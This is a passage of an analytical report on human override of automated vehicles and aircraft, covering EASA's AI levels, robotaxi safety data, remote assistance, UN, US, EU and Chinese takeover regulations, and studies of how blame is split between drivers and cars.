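Sharing a remote supervisor among several aircraft saves money but weakens human override. Suppose she oversees three aircraft, each of which independently needs her attention 2% of the time. While she is helping one, the chance that at least one of the other two also needs her is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. That is tolerable if the others can wait. But a thunderstorm could affect all three together, and a network failure could cut her off from all of them, so each aircraft must be able to land safely without her. If each can, her main contribution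 is to notice problems the automation has not detected, with less information than a pilot on board would have.

Nobody on board these air taxis can intervene on the passengers' behalf, and people who want a steering wheel in a driverless car may find that hard to accept.

### How much authority EASA wants a human to keep

In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes its four levels of artificial intelligence in aviation, which are based on the relationship between the system and its user.

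| Level | What the AI does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Makes every decision without interacting with the AI |
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | Decides |
| 2 | Decides and acts automatically | Oversees the AI |
| 3 | Operates with limited or no human intervention in real time | Supervises from a distance, or is absent |

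A cockpit assistant that recommended a diversion airport would be at Level 1, and one that also changed the route under the pilot's supervision would be at Level 2. EASA (2024) published its first full guidance on Level 2. Level 3 would suit an air taxi that used AI to fly without a pilot. EASA (2026) covered Level 3 for the first time, in draft guidance open for comment until August. By September, according to Ryan (2026), the agency was moving towards separate requirements for different areas of aviation.

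Unlike the SAE levels for cars, EASA's scheme comes with questions about whether a person could do the job assigned to them. The agency's conference paper warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that authorities ask how the system alerts people, how they can override it, and whether their expected role is realistic when something goes wrong. To answer these questions for a Level 2 system, a manufacturer would have to show not only that the system has a disconnect switch, but also that a tired pilot, alone and two hours into a quiet cruise, would notice a problem and press the switch in time.

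## Cars without a steering wheel, and what replaces the driver's override

Passengers in driverless taxis cannot take control, so these taxis are the best available test of whether people need an override. In the Texas survey, about three in four Americans wanted to be able to take over if something went wrong. Yet Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, all with Waymo.

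### Rides without an override

Waymo gives more than half a million paid rides a week across 15 American cities with about 4,000 cars, according to UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* (2026). Service is still concentrated in a few places, and Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg's estimate that San Francisco and Los Angeles had more than 2,100 of the cars in September. Amazon's Zoox has carried more than a million riders in San Francisco and Las Vegas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026). Its cars have no steering wheel or pedals, and passengers face each other. Tesla began commercial rides in its Cybercab, a two-seater without manual controls, in Austin in September 2026.

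Waymo's cars still have a steering wheel because the company adapts existing models, but passengers accept that they may not use it. Zoox's cars have none, so its riders also accept that nobody could drive the car. No study compares how willing people are to ride in each.

These rides refute the strongest form of the claim, that people will not travel without an override. They are weaker evidence about cars that people own, because a taxi passenger never controlled the car. Without a driver, she loses someone who could talk to her and correct the car, but she gives up no control of her own. Someone who is happy to ride in a Waymo may still refuse to buy a car she cannot drive.

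### How far riders can stand for everyone else

People who distrust driverless taxis mostly do not order them, and ridership totals count frequent riders many times. In the Texas survey, only about 7% of adults had ever ridden in a self-driving car. Ridership therefore shows that a sizeable minority will ride without an override at the prices and waiting times offered.

A change at Uber could provide a better test. Since 16 November 2026, people in Las Vegas who order an ordinary Uber may get a Zoox at no extra cost, according to dpa-AFX's *Zoox Robotaxis Now Available On Uber Platform In Las Vegas* (2026). Because these customers did not ask for a Zoox, comparing how often they cancel when assigned one with how often they cancel when assigned a human driver would give a fairly direct measure of reluctance, if Uber published the figures. The comparison would not separate reluctance about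 the missing steering wheel from reluctance about the missing driver.

Local polls offer some evidence about people who don't ride in driverless taxis. GrowSF, a San Francisco political group, found that support for the taxis in the city rose from 44% in 2023 to 67% in 2025, while the AAA Foundation's national surveys showed comfort with robotaxis falling. Familiarity may explain the rise in San Francisco, but the polls cannot isolate its effect, because the taxis were already on the streets at the time of the first poll and Cruise, the operator with the worst reputation, had left by the second.

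Cyclists and pedestrians share the road with these cars whether or not they would ride in one, and they have a say mainly through elected politicians and regulators. Black Engineer's *Robotaxi Service Expansion* (2026) reports that a Minneapolis proposal to require human safety monitors in driverless taxis has met setbacks. California's utilities commission has left riders' consent largely to the companies. According to Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026), it decided on 3 December 2026 not to add a rule that riders must agree to a purpose-built car, though a company that introduces a new kind of vehicle must file an updated plan for notice and consent.

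### The safety record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that, according to the company's latest results from five cities, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 180 crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,020.

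| Kind of crash | Waymo's reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 95% |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 93% |
| Injury crash involving a cyclist | 86% |
| Injury crash involving a motorcyclist | 82% |
| Injury crash between vehicles at a junction | 96% |

Waymo produces these figures itself and takes the human rate from police records. Its empty cars may make the comparison look better for Waymo. Hubbard reports that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard. An empty car has no occupants to injure, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one, so Waymo's overall injury rate should be lower even if the automation drove no better than a person. Empty cars have little effect on the figures for pedestrians and cyclists, who are outside the car, and the reductions for those groups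 are just as large.

The human drivers in the comparison also include drunk drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking. A sober owner of a new car would be safer than the average driver, so switching to a Waymo would reduce her risk by less than 82%. Deaths are still too rare to compare, because at the American rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause only about three over the distance Waymo has covered.

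In a 2024 study, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re also found fewer insurance claims for bodily injury than they would expect from human drivers, with two over 25.3 million miles instead of about 26. Waymo employees helped write this study too.

Tesla has much less evidence. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) reports the company's claim of 3.11 million driverless miles without an injury. A fleet with Waymo's injury-crash rate would have about two such crashes over that distance, with about a one-in-eight chance of having none. Tesla's figure excludes miles with a safety monitor aboard. Nearly all its driverless crashes have been at walking pace, and in one of them a Cybercab with a passenger drove over a raised edge, across a pavement and off the kerb.

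Waymo's record of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or about 0.42 per million kilometres, also gives a failure rate for the balance of errors set out earlier. Suppose a passenger with a steering wheel could prevent 40% of these crashes. Her override would make the car safer only if her mistaken interventions caused fewer than one injury crash in about six million kilometres. The real limit is probably stricter, because other drivers cause many of Waymo's crashes and she could do little about those, and few people who had stopped watching the road could meet it.

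Driverless cars can do well on average and still do badly on one type of road. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, the Los Angeles Times reports, and the company stopped freeway driving everywhere until it resolved the safety issues. It had already halted freeway service for more than two months that summer.

### Stop buttons and remote assistants

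Instead of taking the wheel, passengers can ask the car to stop. A Zoox has a touchscreen beside each seat and an emergency call button above each row, according to Zoox's *Rider Manual*. Waymo's riders can ask the car to pull over through the car's screen or their phone. In both cases, the car chooses where to stop and drives itself there.

The stop button suits a passenger who feels ill or dislikes how the car is driving. It does little for a passenger who sees that the car is about to hit something, because she can only ask the system that missed the danger to find a safe place to stop. If someone stands in front of the car to harass her, she needs the car to drive away, and the button cannot make it do that.

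The main substitute for the driver's override is a remote assistant in an operations centre. Waymo says its assistants answer queries from the car, such as whether a lane is closed, and may suggest a path, but never steer. Germany's Autonomous Driving Act requires a technical supervisor in a similar role, who can approve a manoeuvre the car proposes or switch off the automated driving.

Delay is one reason to limit remote assistants to giving advice. If video takes a quarter of a second to reach the operator and the command takes as long to return, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about seven metres during the delay, in addition to the distance it covers while the operator reacts. The same delay does not matter when a stationary car is waiting for advice. But an assistant who only answers questions cannot help with a danger that the car has not noticed. She is therefore a much better substitute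 for a driver who responds to takeover requests than for one who takes over on her own initiative.

Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars in California needed remote help 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, about four times per 100 rides or once every 330 kilometres. That averages about 73 requests an hour, which two or three assistants could handle if each request took two minutes. Waymo told Senator Markey in February 2026, when it had some 3,000 cars, that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any one time, which is ample on ordinary days.

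### When the substitutes fail

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said that the cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes sent a request to an assistant to confirm it, and that so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late. Human drivers would each have dealt with their own junction, but a car that needs confirmation has to wait for a free assistant. If 1,000 cars sent requests to 70 assistants at the same moment, and each answer took two minutes, the last cars would wait 28 minutes for an assistant.

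In the crash that ended Cruise's service, the car's fallback of pulling over did part of the harm. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then misjudged the type of collision and pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about six metres. A human driver who had felt the impact would very probably have got out to look. California suspended Cruise's permit that month, and General Motors stopped funding its driverless taxis in 2024.

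People on the street have also found a way to override driverless cars. In 2023 activists in San Francisco discovered that a traffic cone on the bonnet would immobilise a driverless taxi, and used it to protest against a service they had had no say in. Anyone can do the same out of boredom or to trap a passenger. During the June 2025 protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, crowds set several Waymo cars on fire. This is little evidence of the public's view of automation, since the protests were about something else, but a crowd can burn a car with no driver in it without confronting anybody.

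### A car that a police officer cannot move

When a car blocks a fire engine, a firefighter can wave or shout at the driver, and if she has collapsed, he can get in and move the car. The steering wheel therefore also serves people outside the car. Waymo lets emergency crews drive its cars by hand once Waymo has switched off the automation, but a Zoox or a Cybercab has no steering wheel, so crews have to either tow the car or ask the company to move it.

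San Francisco's fire department recorded dozens of cases in 2023 in which driverless cars got in its way. Companies publish guides for emergency crews. Tesla's guide runs to about 30 pages and describes functions that authorised staff can reach through the Cybercab's cabin screen, according to Playtech's *Tesla vrea să țină secrete explicațiile despre siguranța Cybercab* (2026). A firefighter is unlikely to remember a different procedure for each make of car during a fire. California has tried to standardise the essentials by requiring driverless cars, since July 2026, to have a two-way voice link to a remote operator. Emergency services can also order a company to clear its fleet from an area, and the company must begin within two minutes. No police officer could give such an order to human drivers so quickly, but it does not help when a single car has stalled across the entrance to a fire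 station.

### American law: Zoox asks and Tesla argues

American manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA checks afterwards. The agency's safety standards were written for cars with drivers. The brake standard, for example, requires that brakes "be activated by means of a foot control" (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*). A company that leaves out the pedal can apply for an exemption or argue that the standard does not apply to its car.

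Zoox at first certified that its own car met every standard, and NHTSA investigated. The agency closed the inquiry after granting an exemption for demonstration rides in August 2025, on condition that Zoox remove or cover its statements of compliance. A second exemption, for commercial use, runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028, covers up to 2,500 cars a year and waives parts of eight standards. Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas* (2026) lists wipers, defrosters, mirrors, sun visors and the manual brake control among the waived requirements. None of the eight standards requires a car to have a steering wheel.

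NHTSA granted the exemption because it found the car's overall safety at least equal to that of a car meeting every standard. That judgment is mostly about equipment, such as whether the Zoox brakes as well as a car with a pedal. The United States has no federal standard yet for how well the software drives. Off the Kuff's *Zoox gets regulatory approval for commercial deployment*, which reproduces a Reuters report, quotes the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, as still wanting "to make sure that the automated driving system will operate appropriately". He expects the first such standards by the end of the Trump administration.

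Until then, NHTSA relies on the conditions of Zoox's exemption. Zoox may not sell the cars to the public, must keep its remote operators in the United States, and has to report crashes and inappropriate stops and publish maps of where it operates. It also needs permission from each state, as Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) notes. NHTSA can expand or narrow what the cars may do, or withdraw the exemption. These powers give it a form of override over the entire fleet, though one that takes days or weeks to use.

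Tesla has not applied for an exemption. It certified the Cybercab as meeting all applicable standards and began commercial rides on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that the audit, which examines how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards do not apply, covers 1,000 cars. A week later the agency sent 21 questions that Tesla had to answer under oath. One was whether the company had fitted temporary controls to certify the car, which might conflict with the rule against disabling required safety equipment. Tesla answered by the extended deadline of 30 October but marked the whole file confidential.

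The argument matters because exempted cars are limited to 2,500 a year, and Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, has said the limit would not apply to the Cybercab. Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors* quotes Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, who sees no reasonable interpretation under which the car complies. Tesla's best argument is presumably that a rule about a driver's foot is meaningless in a car with no driver. But if a manufacturer can decide that for itself, the exemption process has little purpose. The public also cannot judge Tesla's reasoning while Tesla keeps it secret.

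NHTSA is meanwhile rewriting the standards that cause the dispute. It has proposed changes to the standards on braking, gear shifting, wipers and defrosters, and intends to revise others, including those on mirrors and lighting. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* predicts that individual exemptions may then be unnecessary. It also announces new guidance on remote assistance and emergency crews, the first update of the agency's technical guidance since 2017. Guidance is not binding, so under these plans NHTSA would drop the old rules about controls before it has binding rules about their substitutes.

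### United Nations and European rules

In June 2026 the United Nations forum that writes vehicle regulations amended about 90 of them so that they apply to cars with automated driving, including cars without driver controls. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the forum also adopted common rules that require automated systems to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must run an audited safety system, record safety data in the car and monitor performance after sale. The United States supported these rules, but its own standards still govern the cars sold there.

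In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of car before anyone can sell it, so a manufacturer could not do what Tesla did and postpone the argument. The EU has had an approval procedure for fully automated vehicles since 2022. It allows a remote operator to intervene but not to drive, so the law distinguishes between advising a car and steering it.

The procedure also limits driverless cars to 1,500 per model per year, according to Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026), which reports that Tesla plans to build a million Cybercabs a year at its German factory from 2029. Unless Tesla intends to export nearly all of them, its plan depends on the EU raising the limit more than 600-fold.

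## Regulations on driver takeover in partly automated cars

Regulators have to decide how a car that drives itself only on some roads should return control to a driver who may not be watching. The most detailed rules are the United Nations regulations, which bind manufacturers in the European Union, Japan, South Korea and the other places that apply them. They cover what the car must do when the driver switches the system on, how it monitors and warns the driver, how long it waits for the driver to take over, how it stops and what it records. Each country's traffic law determines whether the driver may do something else, such as read mail, while the car drives itself.

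### Level 3: a driver who may look away

Regulation No. 157 has covered Level 3 lane keeping on motorways since January 2021. Its first version limited the system to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes.

The system is off at the start of each journey, and only a deliberate act by the driver can switch it on. It engages only if she is in her seat with her belt fastened and appears able to take over, so a driver who already looks drowsy should be unable to start it. The system must also have detected no fault in itself, and its recorder must be working. The road must be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

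While the system is driving, it must detect at least two kinds of sign that the driver is available, such as a blink and a head movement, in any 30-second period. If it does not, it warns the driver, and it issues a takeover request if she does not react within 15 seconds. It also issues one if she unfastens her seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

If a driver faints just after her last blink, about 55 seconds can pass before the car starts its minimal risk manoeuvre, partly because the car waits at least ten seconds for her to take over. This delay is tolerable only because the car can drive itself in the meantime.

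The car must distinguish a deliberate override from an accidental knock of the wheel. It must also log each override, each takeover request and its cause, each automatic stop, and each time the system switches on or off. If a driver claims after a crash that the car never warned her, investigators can check the log, but it does not show where she was looking or what was on the road.

### Level 2: a driver who stays responsible

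The United Nations regulation on driver assistance, No. 171, took effect in September 2024 and covers Level 2. Because the driver is responsible throughout, there is no handover to regulate. The drafters accepted that a system might not be able to follow every traffic rule in every country, reasoning that the driver would stay involved and make up for its failures. Bainbridge described the same division of labour in industrial plants.

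Regulation No. 171 therefore focuses on keeping the driver engaged. The car must check that her hands are on the wheel, that her eyes are on the road, or both. According to the regulation's introduction, this monitoring cannot directly assess whether she is paying attention. If she seems disengaged, the car must warn her, and if she does not respond, it must come to a complete stop. A Level 2 car can stop if its driver faints, much as a Level 3 car can. But the Level 2 car may not detect a lorry standing in the lane ahead before it has finished warning her.

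To reduce misunderstanding, the regulation also requires manufacturers to tell drivers what the system can do. Manufacturers should not advertise it with terms that national authorities have judged misleading. The drafters conceded that nobody can guarantee that drivers will read or understand the information. They also wanted a common standard for displays, modes and ways of overriding, so that drivers who change cars need not learn them again, but the regulation does not provide one. It defines an override as a temporary intervention through the brake, accelerator, gears or steering. This definition covers both systems that keep steering after an override and systems that stop steering. Owners in the IIHS survey were often wrong about which kind they had.

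### One regulation for Levels 3 and 4

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Both apply to any system that does all the driving under set conditions, so they cover Level 3 and above. Their technical content is largely the same, but the forum adopted two regulations because countries belong to different treaties, one for countries that approve cars before sale and a broader one that includes the United States, China and Canada.

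Both instruments distinguish automated features that may ask a fallback user to take over when they cannot continue from features that never do, even if someone on board could drive. *Automated Driving Roles*, a glossary that compares national and international terms, notes that the fallback user has to be inside the vehicle. A company therefore could not offer a Level 3 car that sent its takeover requests to an operations centre.

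The United Kingdom has suggested considering new requirements for what a car should do when expected remote support does not arrive, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Waymo's cars faced this problem during the San Francisco power cut.

Both types of feature end a failed journey by stopping. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises guidance that SAE proposed in April 2026, under which each must aim to stop in a safe place that the traffic rules allow. The regulation calls the result a "mitigated risk condition", perhaps because a stationary car still poses some risk.

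Regulation No. 157 sets many numerical requirements that an authority can check on a test track. The new instruments rely less on such tests. They depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after sale and a safety case, according to a Japanese official who helped lead the drafting (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

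| Stage | No. 157 (Level 3 lane keeping) | No. 171 (Level 2) | No. 185 (Levels 3 and above) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching on | Driver belted and available, recorder working, motorway-type road | Driver switches it on and stays responsible | Works only within the operating conditions it was built for |
| Watching the driver | Two kinds of sign within the last 30 seconds | Hands, eyes or both | Readiness checks if the feature needs a fallback user |
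| Warning | Takeover request that escalates within 4 seconds | Warnings to a disengaged driver | Signals that the safety case must support |
| Waiting | At least 10 seconds | No handover to wait for | Apparently depends on the situation and the safety case |
| Stopping | In its lane, or on the hard shoulder if it can get there | Complete stop if the driver ignores the warnings | In a safe place if possible |
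| Recording | Log of requests, overrides and automatic stops | Manufacturer monitors how the system performs in use | Log in the car, and monitoring of cars on the road |

Unlike a fixed ten-second wait, a safety case can be adapted to the car. A manufacturer might show, for example, that its system detects roadworks early enough to give the driver 20 seconds' notice, or that it can stop safely without her. But the authority then has to judge the manufacturer's argument while knowing far less about the system. Some of the tools for judging it are also incomplete. In October 2026 the United Kingdom pointed out that Regulation No. 185 contains requirements with no matching provision for assessing them. Japan has raised a further difficulty. When a single AI model does everything from recognising objects to steering, it is hard to establish why the car did something, which a safety case would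 ideally explain.

The new instruments may also change how a driver overrides the automation. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) gives disabling the manual controls while the automation drives as an example of a safeguard against misuse. A driver in such a car could not take over by pulling the wheel. She would have to ask for control and wait for the car to complete a handover procedure, which may take too long if she sees a hazard that the car has missed. The post wrongly places Regulation No. 157 among the rules for lower levels of automation, so its details need some caution, but papers that governments have submitted since also describe a handover procedure.

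### A competent and careful human driver

Regulation No. 185 requires an automated car to at least match a "competent and careful human driver". Regulation No. 157 already used that phrase for collisions that such a driver could avoid, and guidance attached to it models how the driver responds when a vehicle begins to cut in from the next lane. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and a further 0.6 seconds to reach full braking at 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity, or about 7.6 m/s².

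These numbers determine which crashes the model driver could have avoided. If the other vehicle is 40 km/h slower, the gap shrinks by 11.1 metres per second. It shrinks by 12.8 metres before she brakes and by another 11.3 metres before the two speeds match. She therefore needs a gap of about 24 metres to avoid a crash, or about 10 metres if the other vehicle is only 20 km/h slower. By this measure, an automated car that hits a vehicle cutting in 40 km/h slower has done no worse than a careful human if the gap was 15 metres, but has done worse if the gap was 30 metres.

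Regulation No. 185 applies the comparison with a careful driver to driving in general, for which nobody has an equivalent model. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would require manufacturers to explain how they apply the concept and allow for national differences, but would not favor any one method. Two manufacturers could therefore judge their cars by rather different ideas of a careful driver. This flexibility may be unavoidable, since the right way to treat a cyclist on a narrow road varies between countries. It also means that how strict the standard is depends largely on whoever reviews the safety case.

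The standard is more demanding than Waymo's published comparison, because the human drivers in that comparison include careless and drunk ones. But it may not satisfy the public, since few of Bigman and Gray's participants chose a computer that was only as successful as a doctor. A car could meet the law by driving exactly as well as a careful human and still attract few people who had a choice.

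The standard applies to the car while it is driving itself. After a handover, the driver may fall well short of that standard, as many did in the BMW simulator. In some situations the car would do better to stop than to ask the driver to take over. A strict comparison with a careful driver should then count against a takeover request.

### When the new instruments take effect

Reports of when the new rules apply range from about a month after the June vote to January 2027. The January date is correct for Regulation No. 185, provided that no more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months of the notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July 2026. The regulation will then be adopted and enter into force on 30 January 2027. Countries that have objected, or have given notice that they will not yet apply the regulation, will not be bound on that date.

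The global technical regulation has no such waiting period, which may explain the earlier dates. The vote established it, but it has no legal effect in any country until that country writes it into its own rules. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) sets out the procedure for the United States, which helped draft the regulation. Each country in the treaty should start a process for adopting all or part of the text, and must explain in writing if it decides it cannot.

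NHTSA has begun updating its voluntary guidance on topics including displays and controls, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. An American manufacturer that wants to sell a Level 3 car at the end of 2026 therefore faces no federal rule on how long the car must wait for its driver to take over.

### What a driver must show before she gets control

Under the June text, a fallback user must be correctly seated, able to take over, touching the steering control and looking at the part of the scene that matters for driving before the handover can be completed. These checks are close to those in Regulation No. 157 and have the same weakness, since a driver who has just woken up can pass them.

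Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaigning group, proposed stricter rules at a meeting in Sydney in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of their papers. The rules would require drivers to be in a physical position to operate the controls, rather than to be touching the wheel. This would exclude a driver who has reclined her seat but can still reach the wheel with her fingertips. The rules would also let drivers look at several relevant areas, which makes sense because a driver who checks her mirrors is better prepared than one who only looks ahead.

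The most important addition is that the driver should have responded appropriately to the transfer of control. The car would keep driving safely until the procedure was complete, gradually reduce its own steering and braking as she took over, and increase them again if the vehicle began to respond unsafely. If she was not suitably engaged when the available time ran out, the car would end the procedure, stop, and tell her what it had done and why.

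A gradual transfer of control tests how well the driver steers, which earlier checks did not. A driver who is still half asleep may hold the wheel and face forwards, but she will probably steer poorly as the car reduces its control, and the car can then take over again. The danger is that driver and car both steer for several seconds, and she may be unsure how much of the steering is hers. A car that misreads the road and takes control back would also be working against a driver who was right, as MCAS worked against the pilots of the 737 MAX.

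The same countries want clearer rules for drivers who ask to take control. They think the June text could lead people to believe that a car must begin a handover whenever a user asks for one. For features that need no fallback user, they would let the handover begin only if the car assessed the person as able to drive. If the person then failed to engage, the car could resume driving by itself instead of stopping. Under these changes, such cars could refuse a user's request to take over. This would protect a drunk passenger who reaches for the wheel, but it would also deny control to a sober passenger whom the car wrongly assessed as unfit to drive.

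Japan has proposed technical requirements for a lamp that would show people outside when a car is driving itself. In surveys in Japan, Britain, the United States and Germany, about 70% of respondents supported making automated and manual driving distinguishable from outside. For pedestrians deciding whether to look for eye contact, such a lamp would be more useful than any takeover rule.

All of these were still proposals in October 2026. The group that will consider them planned to hold its first session in The Hague in December, and its work programme runs for several years. Regulation No. 185 will therefore almost certainly take effect with the June text.

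### China and Switzerland

China's mandatory standard for automated driving systems, GB 44721-2026, goes further than the global text that China helped to draft. It applies to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The car must monitor whether a Level 3 driver is able to take over. If the driver fails to take over, the car must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre and be able to change lanes while doing so. Under Regulation No. 157, a car that cannot change lanes by itself may stop in the middle of a motorway. The Chinese standard prevents this, one of the worst outcomes of a failed handover, but makes the car more expensive to build.

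GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records China's representative telling the UN working group that the national rules build on the global draft and add more detailed provisions. The standard also requires the fallback user to be in the vehicle, although an earlier Chinese vocabulary for automated driving allowed a remote user. In December 2025, China had already approved its first two Level 3 models, from Changan and Arcfox, for use on designated roads at up to 50 and 80 km/h respectively.

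Switzerland has allowed Level 3 driving since 1 March 2025. *Automated Driving Roles* states that drivers using an approved motorway pilot need not keep watching the road or the car, but must be ready to resume driving when the system prompts them. Under Swiss law, a person who remotely supervises a driverless vehicle is an operator with separate duties, and may approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes. No manufacturer had an approved motorway pilot when the rules took effect, so drivers could not use one at first.

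### Why carmakers retreated from Level 3

By the time the United Nations agreed on a general regulation for Level 3 and above, European manufacturers had largely stopped selling Level 3 cars. Mercedes-Benz and BMW had dropped theirs, at least temporarily. Stellantis presented a system for speeds up to 60 km/h in February 2025 but shelved it within months, citing limited demand.

Regulation No. 157 had allowed 130 km/h since January 2023, yet Drive Pilot reached only 95 km/h, so the regulation was not what kept these systems slow. But the requirements at each stage make Level 3 expensive. A car that must keep driving for ten seconds after a takeover request, and then stop by itself, needs backup steering, braking and power in case the main systems fail. It also has to detect every danger within its operating conditions, which is why Mercedes fitted lidar. A Level 2 car can do without much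 of this because the driver is the backup. The driver also remains responsible, so the manufacturer takes on less legal risk.

BMW and Mercedes charged roughly €6,000 for Level 3 in Germany, and buyers got little for it. If an owner spends 20 minutes a day, 220 days a year, in motorway traffic that the system can handle, she can look away from the road for about 290 hours over four years, at about €20 an hour. If she meets such traffic for only five minutes a day, she pays about €80 an hour. Rain, darkness and roadworks could all prevent the early systems from being used, which reduces the hours further.

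Hands-free Level 2 systems give drivers less freedom but work in many more situations, including at full motorway speed and, in the newest Mercedes system, on city streets. For a driver who mainly wants relief from steering, they may be the better product. The AAA Foundation's surveys, in which only Level 2 became significantly more popular, fit this explanation.

The retreat may be temporary, since Mercedes may return with a faster version, and General Motors and Ford have announced motorway systems for 2028 that will let drivers look away. In December 2026, however, European buyers probably had little or no choice of new cars that would let them read their mail on the motorway.

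Strict requirements for the safer Level 3 handover have probably had the unintended effect of leaving more people to supervise automation, a task people do badly. Meeting the requirements costs so much that manufacturers found it easier to sell Level 2 systems, whose drivers may get no notice at all when the car misses a hazard.

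## Who is blamed and who is liable after a failed handover

Suppose a Level 3 car asks its driver to take over before a lane closure. She puts down her book, steers into the next lane after seven seconds and hits a motorcyclist. Because she could steer, people can blame her for how she responded. A human's power to step in may protect people, or it may mainly give the manufacturer someone else to blame after a crash. Which it does depends on how people assign blame and what the law requires of the driver.

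### How people divide blame between a driver and a car

Awad and Levine (2020) report five studies, run between 2016 and 2019, in which Americans read about a car that kills a pedestrian. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an early version of the work, reproduces the stories. In one, a "robocar" is carrying a man called Hank along a mountain road when it comes upon a pedestrian in its lane and its brakes fail. The car could swerve into the empty lane beside it but stays on course. Hank could override the car and make it swerve, but he decides not to, and the pedestrian dies. In a second version the pedestrian is in the other lane, and Hank kills him by overriding a car that was correctly staying in its own. Two further versions reverse the roles, so that Hank drives and the car can override him.

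Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how blameworthy Hank and the car were and how much each had caused the death. The researchers combined the blame and causation ratings.

When only the human or only the machine had made a mistake, participants blamed the one that made it. In the study of 786 people that compared cars with two drivers, Hank, the human driver, received a blame score of 87 for wrongly overriding the car, and the car received 84 for wrongly overriding him. In each case, the one that had been right scored below 20.

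When both the human and the machine had failed to act, participants blamed the machine less than the human. A further study of 779 people added cars with only one driver. Some participants rated the car, and others rated the company that made it. These were the average ratings when nobody swerved and the pedestrian died.

| Who was driving | Hank | The car or its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Hank, in an ordinary car | 76 | 36 |
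| Hank, in a car that could override him | 73 | 49 |
| The car, with an override for Hank | 70 | 60 |
| The car, with no override | 33 | 76 |

The last two rows come close to isolating the effect of an override. In both, the car makes the same mistake and Hank does nothing, but in one he could have stepped in. Having the override more than doubles his blame and reduces the blame on the car or its maker by 16 points. So the manufacturer benefits from giving him an override, even if he never uses it.

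In the story, however, Hank "decided" not to override, which implies a deliberate choice. People might blame a driver less if she looked up from a book and misjudged the traffic. The gap between human and machine was also smaller in the more realistic studies. It was about 17 points in the two studies above, 11 among 375 people who read the story as a news article, and 2.6 in a similar study of 2,000 people chosen to represent the country. That last study included only cars with an override, so it cannot show how much an override lowers the manufacturer's blame.

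Awad and Levine conclude that the public may react too mildly to faulty automation, so juries may put too little pressure on manufacturers. They suggest that federal safety rules may be needed instead. A gap of 2.6 points is weak evidence for this. People also do not seem lenient towards machines in general. Mayer, Buchner and Bell (2023), in *Humans, machines, and double standards*, had 360 people judge crashes in which either a human or an autonomous vehicle chose whom to sacrifice, with no shared control. Participants found each choice more justifiable when a human made it. Any leniency towards machines therefore seems to arise because a human shares the blame.

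### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this pattern the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, when an automated system fails, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had little control over what it did, which protects the system and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France 447, whose pilots took most of the public blame after the automation handed them control in a very confusing situation.

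The person in the crumple zone has often made a real mistake, but Elish objects that they get blame out of proportion to their control.

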